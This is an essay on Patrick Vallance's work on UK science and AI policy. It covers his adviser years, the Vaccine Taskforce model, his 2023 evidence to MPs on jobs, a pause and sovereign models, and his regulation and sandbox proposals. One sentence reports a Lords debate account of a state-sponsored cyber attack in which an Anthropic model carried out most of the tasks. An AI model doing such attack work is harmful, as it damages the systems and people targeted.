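# Patrick Vallance on AI as UK Chief Scientific Adviser, Science Minister and AI Taskforce Chair

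## Vallance's role as Chief Scientific Adviser and his work on technology policy, 2018–2023

Patrick Vallance is a British physician who has worked on UK science and technology policy for most of the time since 2018. He specialised in cardiovascular disease and became professor of medicine at University College London. He then joined the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) as head of drug discovery, and ran its research and development from 2012 to 2017. He was Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) from 4 April 2018 until April 2023, and called the job his third "or maybe fourth" career in a civil service blog post, *Over 10,000 problem solvers at your disposal* (Vallance, 2019). The GCSA gives the Prime Minister and Cabinet independent scientific advice and heads the Government Office for Science.

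Vallance returned to government in July 2024 as science minister and served until July 2026. On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham made him chair of the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that directs and carries out UK strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), as the Cabinet Office announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

### What the adviser does, and what ministers keep

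Vallance gave his fullest account of the adviser's job just after leaving it, when he appeared before MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 May 2023 (*Sir Patrick Vallance—Valedictory*, 2023). The Labour MP Graham Stringer asked whether it matters which science a chief adviser comes from. Vallance said it generally doesn't, and that the adviser need not be an expert in anything "except in the application of scientific principle and method". He described the work as bringing together people who know the field, probing what they think, and making sure the uncertainties are presented along with the current state of knowledge. He had been chief scientist for COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, without being a climate scientist. The one exception he gave from his own tenure was that knowing how companies make vaccines helped when the country needed them.

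Vallance is not a computer scientist, so AI, like climate, is outside his own expertise. His views on AI deserve the weight one gives to a well-briefed generalist with unusually good access to specialists.

Vallance believed that ministers, rather than their scientific advisers, should make the decisions. MPs had complained that SAGE, the group of scientists that advises government in emergencies, had too few economists on it. Vallance thought this "completely wrong". He argued that a single board merging science with economics would hand ministers a finished answer, when in a democracy it is their job to weigh one good against another. He took the same view of advice he cared about. When an MP asked whether he had told the government that Britain needed a competitive visa system for scientists, he said he had. Asked about the response, he said, "I fed my advice in, and it is for Ministers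 to make decisions." When the MP suggested that ministers never reported back, he replied, "I guess the feedback is the action."

A year earlier he had explained why the two roles should stay apart. "You do not want your policy accountability mixed with your independent advice," he told MPs at the Science and Technology Committee's hearing on *The Work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser* (2022). By that argument, his own later statements should carry less weight as independent advice. From July 2024 he was bound by collective responsibility, the convention that ministers publicly support agreed government policy even if they privately disagree. A minister who disagrees can argue in private, keep quiet or resign. When Vallance defended a policy in those two years, he was giving the government's agreed position, which revealed little about whether he would have chosen it. The Taskforce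 job has not restored his independence, because the unit exists to deliver the Prime Minister's AI agenda.

An adviser can speak more freely than a minister, but must still be discreet. In March 2022 MPs asked Vallance when Britain should give up waiting to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. He repeated his advice to join if possible but left the timing to the science minister. In May 2023, a few weeks after leaving office, he called Horizon "essential" and said that staying out would be a mistake. His opinion had hardly changed, but he put it more bluntly. The best evidence of his personal views therefore comes from between April 2023 and July 2024, when he was neither adviser nor minister.

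### From the capability review to the science and technology framework

Vallance told MPs that when he arrived in 2018 he had meant to concentrate on the science system inside government, climate, and innovation. AI was not among these priorities, but his work on the science system and innovation built much of the machinery that later handled AI policy.

He began with the civil service. In November 2019 the Treasury and his office, the Government Office for Science, published *Realising our ambition through science* (2019), a review of the government's scientific capability. Vallance described science as "weak and fragmented in some departments", according to Global Government Forum's *Official review aims to boost science capability in UK government* (2020). One of the review's 15 recommendations was that every department publish a list of the research questions it wants answered. Recruitment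 was also a problem, because only about 10% or 11% of entrants to the general fast stream, the graduate scheme that feeds the senior civil service, had a science or engineering degree.

The results were mixed. By March 2022 every department had signed up to the lists of questions, and all but a couple had a chief scientific adviser from outside. The government had also adopted a 50% target for recruitment, but Vallance admitted in May 2023 that there had been little progress beyond that. The pandemic had begun a few months after the review. He wanted most of these recruits to be generalists who knew some science, not working scientists. His successor, the mathematical biologist Angela McLean, was still asking for the same thing that November, when she gave evidence on AI to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Large language models*, 2023). She wanted officials who could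 look at a bad experiment and say "That will not do", and said somebody had recently shown her one with no replicates, though she would not say where.

In 2021 the government gave Vallance a second post, National Technology Adviser, and created the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of ministers chaired by the Prime Minister. Vallance told MPs that his first job was "science for policy" and his second was "policy for science". As Chief Scientific Adviser he provided evidence for other people's decisions, while as National Technology Adviser he helped to decide how the country should support science and technology. The second role put him much closer to policy than his remarks about independence would suggest. He accepted that it was fair to ask whether one person should do both.

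One of Vallance's safeguards was a small group in the Government Office for Science that measured how Britain compared with other countries in areas such as patents, company formation and skills. He kept it separate from policymakers because, he said, they tend to want to call everything "world leading".

Vallance was less keen on a ministry for science. In March 2022 he told MPs that science belonged inside every department, and that other departments would forget about it if the government moved it somewhere central. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak's government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Vallance told MPs that May that it was "a structure that can work", but said the council mattered more because it carried the Prime Minister's authority into every department.

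According to McLean, *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023) was the first major publication of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Vallance had written it. It came out on 6 March and sets out ten actions for the government to complete by 2030. McLean described several of them to the Lords: research investment, skills, finance for young technology companies, and government purchasing that encourages new products. The list rests on the view that Britain invents things but fails to make money from them because several parts of the system go wrong together, so repairing one part achieves little. Vallance thought the weakest part was scale-up, the stage at which a promising company needs hundreds of millions of pounds and tends to find the money abroad.

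The framework lists AI as one of five critical technologies, along with engineering biology, future telecoms, semiconductors and quantum technologies. The National Science and Technology Council was to review the list every year, as the trade body techUK explained in *The government's Science and Technology Framework is a welcome step*. AI also shared up to £250 million of new money with quantum science and engineering biology, according to Chemistry World's *Science superpower strategy welcomed but concerns over UK association to Horizon persist*. The foreword gives the example of using AI to predict when machinery is about to fail, so that firms can repair it first. The framework presents AI as an industry to build and a tool to adopt, and does not set out Vallance's thinking about its dangers.

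### The Vaccine Taskforce as a way of running government

Vallance set up the Vaccine Taskforce in spring 2020 to secure COVID-19 vaccines for the UK. The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) dated its creation to April, while Vallance recalled that it began in March and that the venture capitalist Kate Bingham took over in May. He has conceded that running it was arguably outside the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's remit, and said he did it because he knew how.

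In February 2021 Vallance wrote a one-page note on why the Vaccines Task Force had worked, *Key features of the Vaccines Task Force* (Vallance, 2021), which the official COVID inquiry later published. He listed seven features, several of which depend on each other. One person with a clear, measurable goal was accountable for the whole activity, answered to the Prime Minister, and could decide quickly because there were very few committees. Specialists in manufacturing and research came in fast from outside government, but the unit sat inside an existing department, which could arrange their contracts and computers without delay.

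The Treasury normally asks whether a project offers value for money, but here it had to invest knowing that every project might fail. The Taskforce planned its purchases alongside the research from the start, so a small company deciding whether to work on a vaccine could see a buyer at the end of the process. Vallance thought this was why such companies took part. The government also offered to put firms in early contact with regulators, help with clinical trials and share the risk. The last of the seven features was that the planners thought from the beginning about what the effort would leave behind.

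Vallance believes this model can work in ordinary times. Stringer put an objection to him in May 2023, attributing it to Bingham: people break rules and take risks in an emergency, but the civil service cannot carry that behaviour into everyday work. Vallance agreed that every organisation has this trouble. After each crisis at GSK, managers had asked how to "bottle" the way everyone had behaved. But he pointed out that the design predated the pandemic and came from a paper on how to run a government "mission". In his view the model "does not require an emergency", though it does require departments to accept a unit that cuts across their boundaries.

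The Council for Science and Technology's *Principles for running a successful mission* (2018) supports his account of the history. In it, he and the Prime Minister's outside science advisers had already called for a single accountable leader, a full-time team of around eight to ten people, ring-fenced money, and only a few fixed decision points with freedom to act in between. They also wanted to reward a team for deciding quickly that a project would not work. However, under the 2018 principles a department's top civil servant would choose the mission leader, who would report to that department's ministers, whereas the head of the Vaccine Taskforce answered to the Prime Minister. The 2018 team would come mainly from within departments, with outsiders if it needed them, but the 2021 note lists outsiders first.

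An emergency makes those features easy to get. When thousands of people are dying, a Prime Minister has time for one unit, and the Treasury will risk losing everything it puts in. Vallance and his colleagues wrote the plan in 2018, so they did not need a crisis to think of it, but that does not show that the plan works without one. What happened next is not very encouraging. According to LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023), the government dismantled the approach for vaccines while adopting it as a model for work on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction. The results of those efforts would be a much better test of his claim than the vaccines were.

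The measurable goal may be the hardest part of the Vaccine Taskforce to copy. Vallance put it fourth on his list of lessons in 2021, but he put a "clear, time-bound, measurable objective" first when he applied the seven lessons to climate policy in a November 2023 podcast, reported by the New Statesman (2023). The Cabinet Office compared the AI Taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce, but the AI Taskforce's job of transforming public services and unlocking growth has a much less clear end point than a vaccine programme.

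### A thin record on AI before 2023

Vallance and his office published little about AI between 2018 and 2022, and what there is mostly concerns innovation.

The earliest and most useful source for this period is *Reforming the governance of technological innovation* (2018), a letter to the Prime Minister that Vallance and the biologist Nancy Rothwell wrote in September 2018 as co-chairs of the Council for Science and Technology. They worried that regulators would react late to new technologies, or discourage useful ones by accident. They asked for a team to watch for technologies that would need new rules, and suggested the use of data and AI in medicine as one of its first subjects. They wanted guidance, codes of practice and technical standards to take the place of some formal law. They also praised the regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial in which firms test products under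 relaxed rules, which the UK's financial regulator had pioneered, but asked the government to evaluate such schemes properly before building on them.

Vallance and Rothwell wrote only briefly about risk in the letter. They named "machine autonomy" and genome editing as technologies that raise ethical issues, and said these issues can differ between applications and contexts. Vallance later took the similar position that regulators should concentrate on how people use AI.

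Three years later, he wrote an article for *Algorithm*, a magazine that the Office for Artificial Intelligence produced around the launch of the National AI Strategy in September 2021. His subject was AlphaFold, a system from the London company DeepMind that predicts the structure of proteins. The system had made freely available results that would have taken decades of laboratory work, which understandably impressed a former head of drug discovery. He then turned to his usual themes of horizon scanning, procurement, and funding risky projects while accepting that some will fail. He did not discuss any danger from AI. AI was also not among the three priorities for the year ahead that he gave MPs in March 2022, which were still the science system, climate and innovation.

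Vallance's office, the Government Office for Science, produced its first short assessment of AI at the very end of his term. Staff finished it in January 2023 and published a summary, the office's *RTA* (2023), on 29 March. RTA stands for "rapid technology assessment", which the office's *Building a shared understanding of emerging technologies* (2023) describes as a type of briefing meant to give policymakers an accessible overview of a field. The summary includes the kind of unflattering international rankings that Vallance liked. Britain came fourth in the world for AI research publications between 2017 and 2022, seventh for patents, and between third and sixth for investment, depending on the type of AI.

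It also describes foundation models, the large systems that developers train once on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. It warns that a defect in a foundation model passes to everything built on top of it, and that the cost of making one could leave control with a handful of organisations. Both problems remain relevant. It also raises concerns about trustworthiness and energy use. The summary does not mention jobs, deliberate misuse or people losing control of AI systems. A longer report on AI, which the same office published before Vallance arrived and Tech Monitor covered at the time, had discussed the labour market.

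Vallance could certainly have given more advice in conversation that nobody outside government heard. But he told MPs that all the reports from his time had come out, though he had to "battle a bit" over some of them. If that is right, the gap in written advice is probably real, and the pandemic explains much of it. By March 2022, SAGE had met 105 times on COVID alone.

The Government Office for Science carried out its main study of AI risk under Vallance's successor, Angela McLean. The office recorded that staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, so the work began in the month Vallance left. McLean called the result "honest brokerage", because it set out what different experts believed without choosing between them. Vallance's own move into AI policy began in December 2022, when the government asked him to advise on how "pro-innovation regulation" could help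 new technologies. This brief, set out in the *Terms of reference for the review of regulation for emerging technologies* (2022), fixed the direction of his advice before he started. He delivered his report on digital technologies in March 2023, and in May MPs questioned him at length about AI.

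## What he told MPs in May 2023 about jobs, risks and a pause

Vallance gave the committee his own views on AI on 3 May 2023, a few weeks after he left office. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, introduced the AI questions as "quick-fire scientific nerdery", and most of his answers were a paragraph or less. He got some of his economic history wrong, perhaps because he was speaking off the cuff.

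The Independent's headline, *AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution*, comes from one sentence of his evidence, though the article reports much of the rest. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, he makes the comparison while listing three concerns: telling truth from falsehood, jobs, and models doing things nobody expected. When another Conservative, Tracey Crouch, asked how he would reassure the public, he began with the benefits, such as better medical imaging and easier everyday work for lawyers.

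### Truth and unexpected behaviour

Vallance thought truth was the most immediate of these problems. He wanted to know how people would judge what was real once AI could imitate many things, and he suggested marking AI output where appropriate so that nobody "inadvertently" took it for something else. Marking would help prevent honest mistakes but would do much less to stop people who set out to deceive, since they have good reason to leave the mark off.

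He was less definite about models that start to do things "you really did not expect". He said this might be a longer-term question and that people disagreed about how far it could go. He didn't take a side, but urged the MPs to find out why the experts disagreed and what each was assuming. He also wanted them to look into the theory that AI development would end in one massive model.

It was good advice. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the engineer Lord Tarassenko described a disagreement of this kind (Hansard, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, thinks that AI far beyond human ability may be close. Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, thinks it is a long way off, because he believes that language is only a small part of intelligence and that nobody will get there by building on language models. An MP who knows this can ask for evidence about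 what language models can learn, which is more useful than counting worried experts.

Vallance left deliberate misuse off his list, except for any part that falls under truth. Peers gave it a lot of attention in the later Lords debate. Baroness Foster described a Chinese state-sponsored cyber attack in which a model from the American company Anthropic carried out 80% to 90% of the tasks. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath repeated a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that individuals might use AI to develop biological weapons.

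### The industrial revolution comparison

Vallance told the MPs that in the industrial revolution "the initial effect was a decrease in economic output", as people adjusted to different jobs, and the benefit came later. He concluded that the government should "get ahead of that" by working out which jobs and sectors AI would affect most and planning how to retrain people.

Economic historians have not found the fall in output. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that British output per worker grew by 0.26% a year between 1760 and 1800, 0.63% between 1800 and 1830, and 1.12% between 1830 and 1860. Growth was slow at first, but output rose throughout, and total output rose faster than these figures because the population was also growing.

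Wages are a different matter, and Vallance may have been half-remembering them. Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. They did not rise between 1800 and 1830. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% against 90%.

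Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose and took a larger share of national income. Factory owners and other property owners did the saving, and they needed those profits to pay for more machines and buildings. Once they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, around the middle of the century, wages began to keep pace with output.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputes much of this. His 2020 paper *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* puts the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at about 38%. His larger objection is to the prices Allen used. Labour's share of national income is (w/p) ÷ (Y/L), where w is the money wage, p is the price of what the country produces and Y/L is output per worker. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought, because nobody had yet published good annual figures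 for p. The difference matters because Britain exported a great deal of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, while workers spent their wages on other things. With the newer figures, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4%. Crafts also found that profits took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners.

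Crafts concluded that the puzzle of the industrial revolution is how little it raised productivity for so long. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and workers' living standards by about 12%. He warned economists against using the period as an example of labour-saving technology enriching owners at workers' expense.

Vallance was right that workers waited a long time for the benefits, though he was wrong about output. The dispute between Allen and Crafts also affects his remedy of retraining. If Allen is right, a country can get richer for decades while its workers gain almost nothing, and retraining would not have fixed that, because the gains went to the owners of capital. On Crafts's figures, there was little gain to share, and workers might do better with a technology that raised productivity quickly.

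### A job only humans can do

Vallance told MPs that AI might leave many people without a job, or might leave them with "a job that only humans can do". His example of the good outcome was medicine, where patients might get more time with their doctor.

Later research helps to explain what separates the two. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, but the effect depended on which tasks. Klein Teeselink explained why in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. Pay tends to rise when AI takes over the easy parts of a job, because fewer people can do the harder work that remains,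 and tends to fall when AI takes over the hard parts, because more people can then do the job.

By this reasoning, doctors should gain from AI that writes up their notes and worry more about AI that makes the diagnosis. Vallance said only that more time with the doctor "could" happen. A health service with a waiting list could instead use every hour that AI saves to see more patients, which might be the better choice.

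In July 2025, when Vallance was science minister, he answered a written question about what assessment the government had made of AI's effect on the job market. He replied that the government was "planning for a range of plausible outcomes" and monitoring the data (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He didn't name a sector, give an estimate or mention retraining. In 2023 he had wanted to know which jobs AI would affect and what the plan was, and this answer would not have satisfied him. But he was speaking for the government, so the answer doesn't show that he had stopped worrying.

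### What has happened to British jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring in Britain comes from another study by Klein Teeselink. He used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, and scored firms by how many of their workers' tasks AI could do in half the usual time. He compared high-scoring and low-scoring firms before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, he told Singh, the two groups had followed similar paths. Afterwards, employment at the high-scoring firms fell by 4.5% relative to the others, junior posts fell by 5.8%, and these firms became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise a vacancy, as Noah Vickers reported for PoliticsHome. Most of the effect was in well-paid industries and occupations.

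Klein Teeselink thinks firms may have cut back because they are unsure whether they will need people in a few years, rather than because AI is already doing the work.

Job adverts show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a blog post by a member of the Bank of England's statistics division, ranked 26 groups of occupations by exposure to AI. Online adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. These appear to be average yearly falls between 2023 and early 2026. Adverts for customer service jobs fell by 23% and those for administrative jobs by 22%.

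However, British employers had also hired too many people after the pandemic, and the minimum wage and payroll taxes went up in those years. Finance, technology and professional services, where much of the exposed work is, had also gone furthest in adopting remote work, which makes it more expensive to train junior staff. Schlicht thinks it is too early to say how much of the fall AI caused. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that the junior share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. The shared pattern suggests a shared cause, but all four countries took up both AI and remote work, so it is again hard to tell how much AI contributed.

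Total employment looks much healthier. In *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio used official survey data up to March 2026 and found that employment had grown between 1.7% and 6.1% faster since ChatGPT in occupations highly exposed to AI than in barely exposed ones. Building trades, warehousing and delivery lost jobs, while programming stayed above its long-run trend. The exposed occupations were also growing faster before ChatGPT, so Serôdio doesn't attribute the difference to AI. Bloomberg Economics similarly found that vacancies in exposed roles were already falling before ChatGPT and have risen since the summer of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026).

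Fewer adverts and steady employment can both be true, because a firm that stops advertising can keep its existing staff for years. Klein Teeselink's finding that employment fell is harder to reconcile with the official survey, although he compared firms and Serôdio compared occupations. There is fairly good evidence that junior hiring has weakened in exposed work, but not that AI is the main reason, and there is no sign yet of a fall in the total number of jobs. None of this rules out Vallance's comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which, on Crafts's figures, an economist looking at Britain in 1775 would hardly have noticed.

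The government has since done part of what he asked for in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a research body it set up in June 2026, while he was still science minister, to study how AI is affecting jobs, productivity and growth. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson chairs the institute, and more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data with it on how they use AI at work. It does not make policy. According to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a minister told MPs in November 2026 that the Chancellor had given the institute another £23 million, that every adult could take free AI training, and that the government aimed to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030.

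Most of this training teaches people to use AI, which should help an office worker whose job is changing. But Vallance had also asked about plans to retrain people, and a call-centre worker whose job has gone may need a different occupation. The minister mentioned new apprenticeships, which come closer to retraining, but they were for young people.

### "Unilaterally falling behind"

Graham Stringer asked whether people who wanted to pause AI development were wrong, given that China and other countries would carry on anyway. Vallance replied that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem to him "a very sensible approach", and Stringer agreed.

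The best-known call for a pause was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories did not act quickly.

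Vallance gave a good argument against Britain pausing alone, but the letter's signatories had not proposed that. Stringer's point about China is a more serious objection to the letter, because if some laboratories refused to stop or cheated, a pause meant for everyone would hold back only those that complied. But to reject the letter on those grounds, Vallance would have needed to argue that other countries would refuse or that nobody could check whether they complied, and he did neither.

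Some of Vallance's other remarks support a pause and others count against it. Fletcher had just asked whether AI needed something like the UN climate conferences. Vallance agreed that it was a global issue, said no country could protect itself alone, and called for "an international position on how to think about this". The fact that no country can protect itself alone is also the main reason for wanting an international pause. But in the same answer he said he would regulate how people apply AI and not the advance of the technology. That would count against a pause even if every country signed up, but he gave Stringer a different argument against the letter.

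In the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass people at everything. This was narrower than the pause proposed in 2023, because countries could go on developing more limited systems. Hunt argued that even rivals have a reason to agree, because no country gains from losing control of its own military systems or infrastructure. He pointed out that governments had negotiated treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally difficult times. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer as another precedent.

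Several peers shared Hunt's fears but doubted his solution. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would not join. Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. The Conservative Lord Markham came closest to Vallance when he objected to a "one-sided moratorium", and explained why an agreement might become one-sided. Nuclear weapons need large plants that other countries can observe, yet North Korea still got them. He thought superintelligent AI would take fewer resources and be easier to hide.

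Hunt was asking for an agreement between countries, so Vallance's argument doesn't apply to his proposal. Markham's argument is a valid objection to it if Markham is right about how easily a country could hide the work. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who replied for Vallance's department, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depended on being competitive in a world that uses AI, which is close to what Vallance had told Stringer.

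### Testing other people's models, or building one

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked Vallance whether he worried that large foreign companies dominated AI, and whether Britain should have its own "sovereign capability". Vallance wanted Britain to be able to use large models, probe them, find their weaknesses and help to improve them. He did not want it to build a rival model, and compared doing so to past attempts to invent a new internet. He doubted that a publicly funded project would produce a better language model than the big companies had already made, and thought trying would be a poor use of money. He said DeepMind might manage it from London, but that it was American-owned.

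"But I may be wrong," he added. When Clark told him that other witnesses had recommended a sovereign capability, he said they might be right.

The main argument for a sovereign model is that it would reduce the dependence on foreign companies that Clark had asked about. A foreign company can raise its prices, change its model or withdraw it, and its own government can order it to do so. British experts who know every weakness of that model still can't make the company keep supplying it. Probing models helps with safety and with choosing what to buy, but if a hospital or an army relies on one, somebody has to own a substitute. Vallance objected on grounds of cost and the chance of success, and a government could accept all of this and still decide that a second-best model is worth having as insurance.

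Britain has since paid for the testing he wanted, through the AI Security Institute, which Lloyd told the Lords had tested more than 30 models. The government also went further than he suggested in 2025, when it set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million to back British start-ups and growing companies. A minister told peers that the unit was meant to let the UK "access, shape and, where necessary, control critical AI capabilities", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister spoke of creating "national AI champions" in strategically important sectors, but did not promise a publicly built competitor to the largest American models.

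## His 2023 advice on regulating AI, and the dispute over copyright

In the three months before he spoke to MPs about jobs and a pause, Vallance gave the government written advice on AI. Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, had asked him how regulation could attract investment and help British technology companies grow. Vallance replied on 17 February 2023 with a letter of general principles, *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023). The first full report in the same review, the Digital Technologies Review (Vallance, 2023), followed in March.

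Two technology entrepreneurs helped him write the review: Matt Clifford, who works with start-ups, and Priya Lakhani, who founded Century Tech, an education company that uses AI. In its response, HM Government (2023) thanked them for working "hand-in-hand with industry" and accepted every recommendation. The review is only about a dozen pages long, and much of it concerns drones, satellites, self-driving vehicles and public data.

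### What he thought was wrong with regulation

The review describes four problems, starting with fragmentation. More than ten regulators had digital technologies directly in their remit, and their duties overlapped and sometimes conflicted. A company launching a satellite from Britain, for example, needed one licence from the Civil Aviation Authority, another from the communications regulator Ofcom, and possibly an export licence too.

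The next two are pacing, because technology changes faster than the rules, and skills, because regulators struggle to compete with private companies for people who understand AI. The last is incentives. Vallance thought regulators had no clear reward for taking a risk on a new product, so they tended to reduce risk further. This is plausible, because people are much more likely to notice a harmful product that a regulator approved than a useful one that never reached the market.

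His February letter had listed a fifth problem, capacity. The medicines regulator had responded quickly to the pandemic partly by taking staff off their usual work, which created a large backlog. The review left out capacity, although running trials for new products takes a lot of staff time.

Fragmented regulation was still a problem three years later. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms from AI but that no single body co-ordinated them. Vallance had been concerned about small companies that have to deal with several regulators, while the committee of MPs and peers was concerned about people who are harmed by AI and can't get redress from any regulator.

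Vallance recommended regulating a new technology in three stages. At first, Britain should be flexible and willing to differ from other countries, so that it can set the standards others later adopt. It should then let firms experiment under supervision and learn from the results. Once the technology is established, Britain should align its rules with other countries' so that its companies can sell abroad.

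This order suits a product that spreads slowly. A general-purpose AI model can reach millions of users within weeks of leaving the laboratory, so the first stage may be over before a regulator has tried anything. Setting different rules early is also risky, because if a larger market settles on other standards, British firms will have to meet those anyway.

### The industry's view of timing

Vallance attributed two of the review's most important claims to industry. One is that Britain had a "12-to-24-month window" to become one of the best places in the world to build companies that make foundational AI. The other is that regulating too early is the greater risk. He had also consulted regulators and academics, but he didn't report what they thought of either claim.

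Companies can reliably say which rules slow them down and which countries are trying to attract them. They are less reliable on whether early regulation is worse than late regulation, because they bear most of the burden of early rules, while the harm from late ones may fall on other people. Vallance had made a milder claim in his own voice in his February letter, writing that early regulation "can be harmful" to new technologies.

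The review reported industry's message that government should avoid regulating too early. It recommended that officials keep talking to companies and build up their own expertise so that they could shape the rules "at the right time". When HM Government listed the recommendations it was accepting, the ninth began with advice to avoid regulating too early. It no longer attributed this to industry, so what companies had told Vallance looked like his own advice as Chief Scientific Adviser.

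The window closed in March 2025 at the latest. It is hard to say whether Britain used it, because the review didn't define success or explain why the window would last only two years.

The review says little about the risks of AI. It mentions them in general terms, says that the acceptable level depends on the sector, and says regulators should weigh them against what would be lost without innovation. It does not discuss people using advanced models to make weapons, or developers losing control of such models. This is partly because Hunt had asked about growth. But in May Vallance told MPs that models might do things nobody expected, a concern that does not appear in the review.

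### Regulating the application

Vallance wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI. In February he advised Hunt that "where applicable" it was important to regulate the application of a technology "rather than the technology itself". He was firmer in May, when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he "would not regulate the advance of the technology". Katherine Fletcher, one of the MPs, then asked whether there should be a framework for what goes into AI models. He took this to be a question about training data, and said that "over-regulating input at the moment would probably just stifle innovation".

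This approach works well where a field already has a competent regulator. A mistake by a system that reads medical scans is far more serious than a mistake by one that recommends films, so a single rule for the model behind both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The medical regulator also knows how to judge whether a device is safe.

Leaving AI to each sector's regulator works less well when the fault is in the underlying foundation model, a problem Vallance's office had raised that same March. A medical regulator can reject a faulty product, but it can't make the developer repair the model, and the financial regulator may have to find the same fault again. Some of the worst uses also have no regulator, because criminals use AI without applying for a licence.

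The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a related criticism in 2026. It said large AI developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a problem. The committee wanted the law to put responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That will sometimes be the developer, and rules about applications don't cover developers. As a minister, Vallance kept his principle for most AI but also defended binding rules for developers of the most powerful models.

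### The sandbox

The review's first recommendation was that several regulators jointly run a regulatory sandbox for AI, to be operating within six months. Firms would apply by a deadline and test their products on real customers under relaxed rules, without risking fines or liability. At the end, the regulators would jointly decide on any licence or rule change and publish what they had learned for other companies.

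Without the sandbox, a company with an AI medical device, one of the products Vallance suggested starting with, might have to satisfy a medical regulator and a data protection regulator separately, not knowing whether they would agree. Companies also wanted clear rules soon but did not want regulation too early. The sandbox could help with this by giving one firm a clear answer without setting a rule for everyone.

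In 2018 Vallance and Nancy Rothwell asked the government to evaluate sandboxes properly before building on them. In his letter to Hunt, Vallance credited the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox with helping Britain become a leader in financial technology, but he did not cite an evaluation.

The government accepted the idea but gave itself six to 12 months. When the MP Tracey Crouch asked whether he was happy with that, Vallance said "the quicker you do these things, the better", and added that ministers would want to do it properly. Some regulators had already started an "embryonic" sandbox, which he thought was a good start. A few minutes later, discussing a delay to his advice about satellites, he admitted to the committee that "it is much easier to write a review than to implement the solution".

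Regulators built parts of what he wanted. In April 2024 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators, opened a pilot service that gave companies joint answers to their questions about AI. The review had suggested such services as an addition to the sandbox. The medicines regulator also started a sandbox for AI medical devices that year, though mostly on its own.

The government returned to the larger idea in October 2025, when Vallance was a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) asked for evidence on an economy-wide sandbox, which could make "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products that existing rules held back. In March 2026 the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules the sandbox could never change. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the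 government that the sandbox would have safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

The version that opened in 2026 can't change any rules. The government announced it on 8 June in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026), with legal services as the first sector. Three legal regulators and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, advise the firms taking part. Applications opened on 3 August (*Advisory AI Growth Lab legal services*, 2026), with a deadline of 27 September (*Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services*, Solicitors Regulation Authority, 2026).

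Firms in the AI Growth Lab can discuss regulatory problems with regulators and find out how existing requirements apply to them. They get no money, approval or "safe harbour", according to Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab* (2026), so a firm that breaks a rule during the trial can still face the usual penalties. The lab brings several regulators together, as Vallance wanted, but it leaves out the relaxed rules and protection from fines that made his proposal a sandbox.

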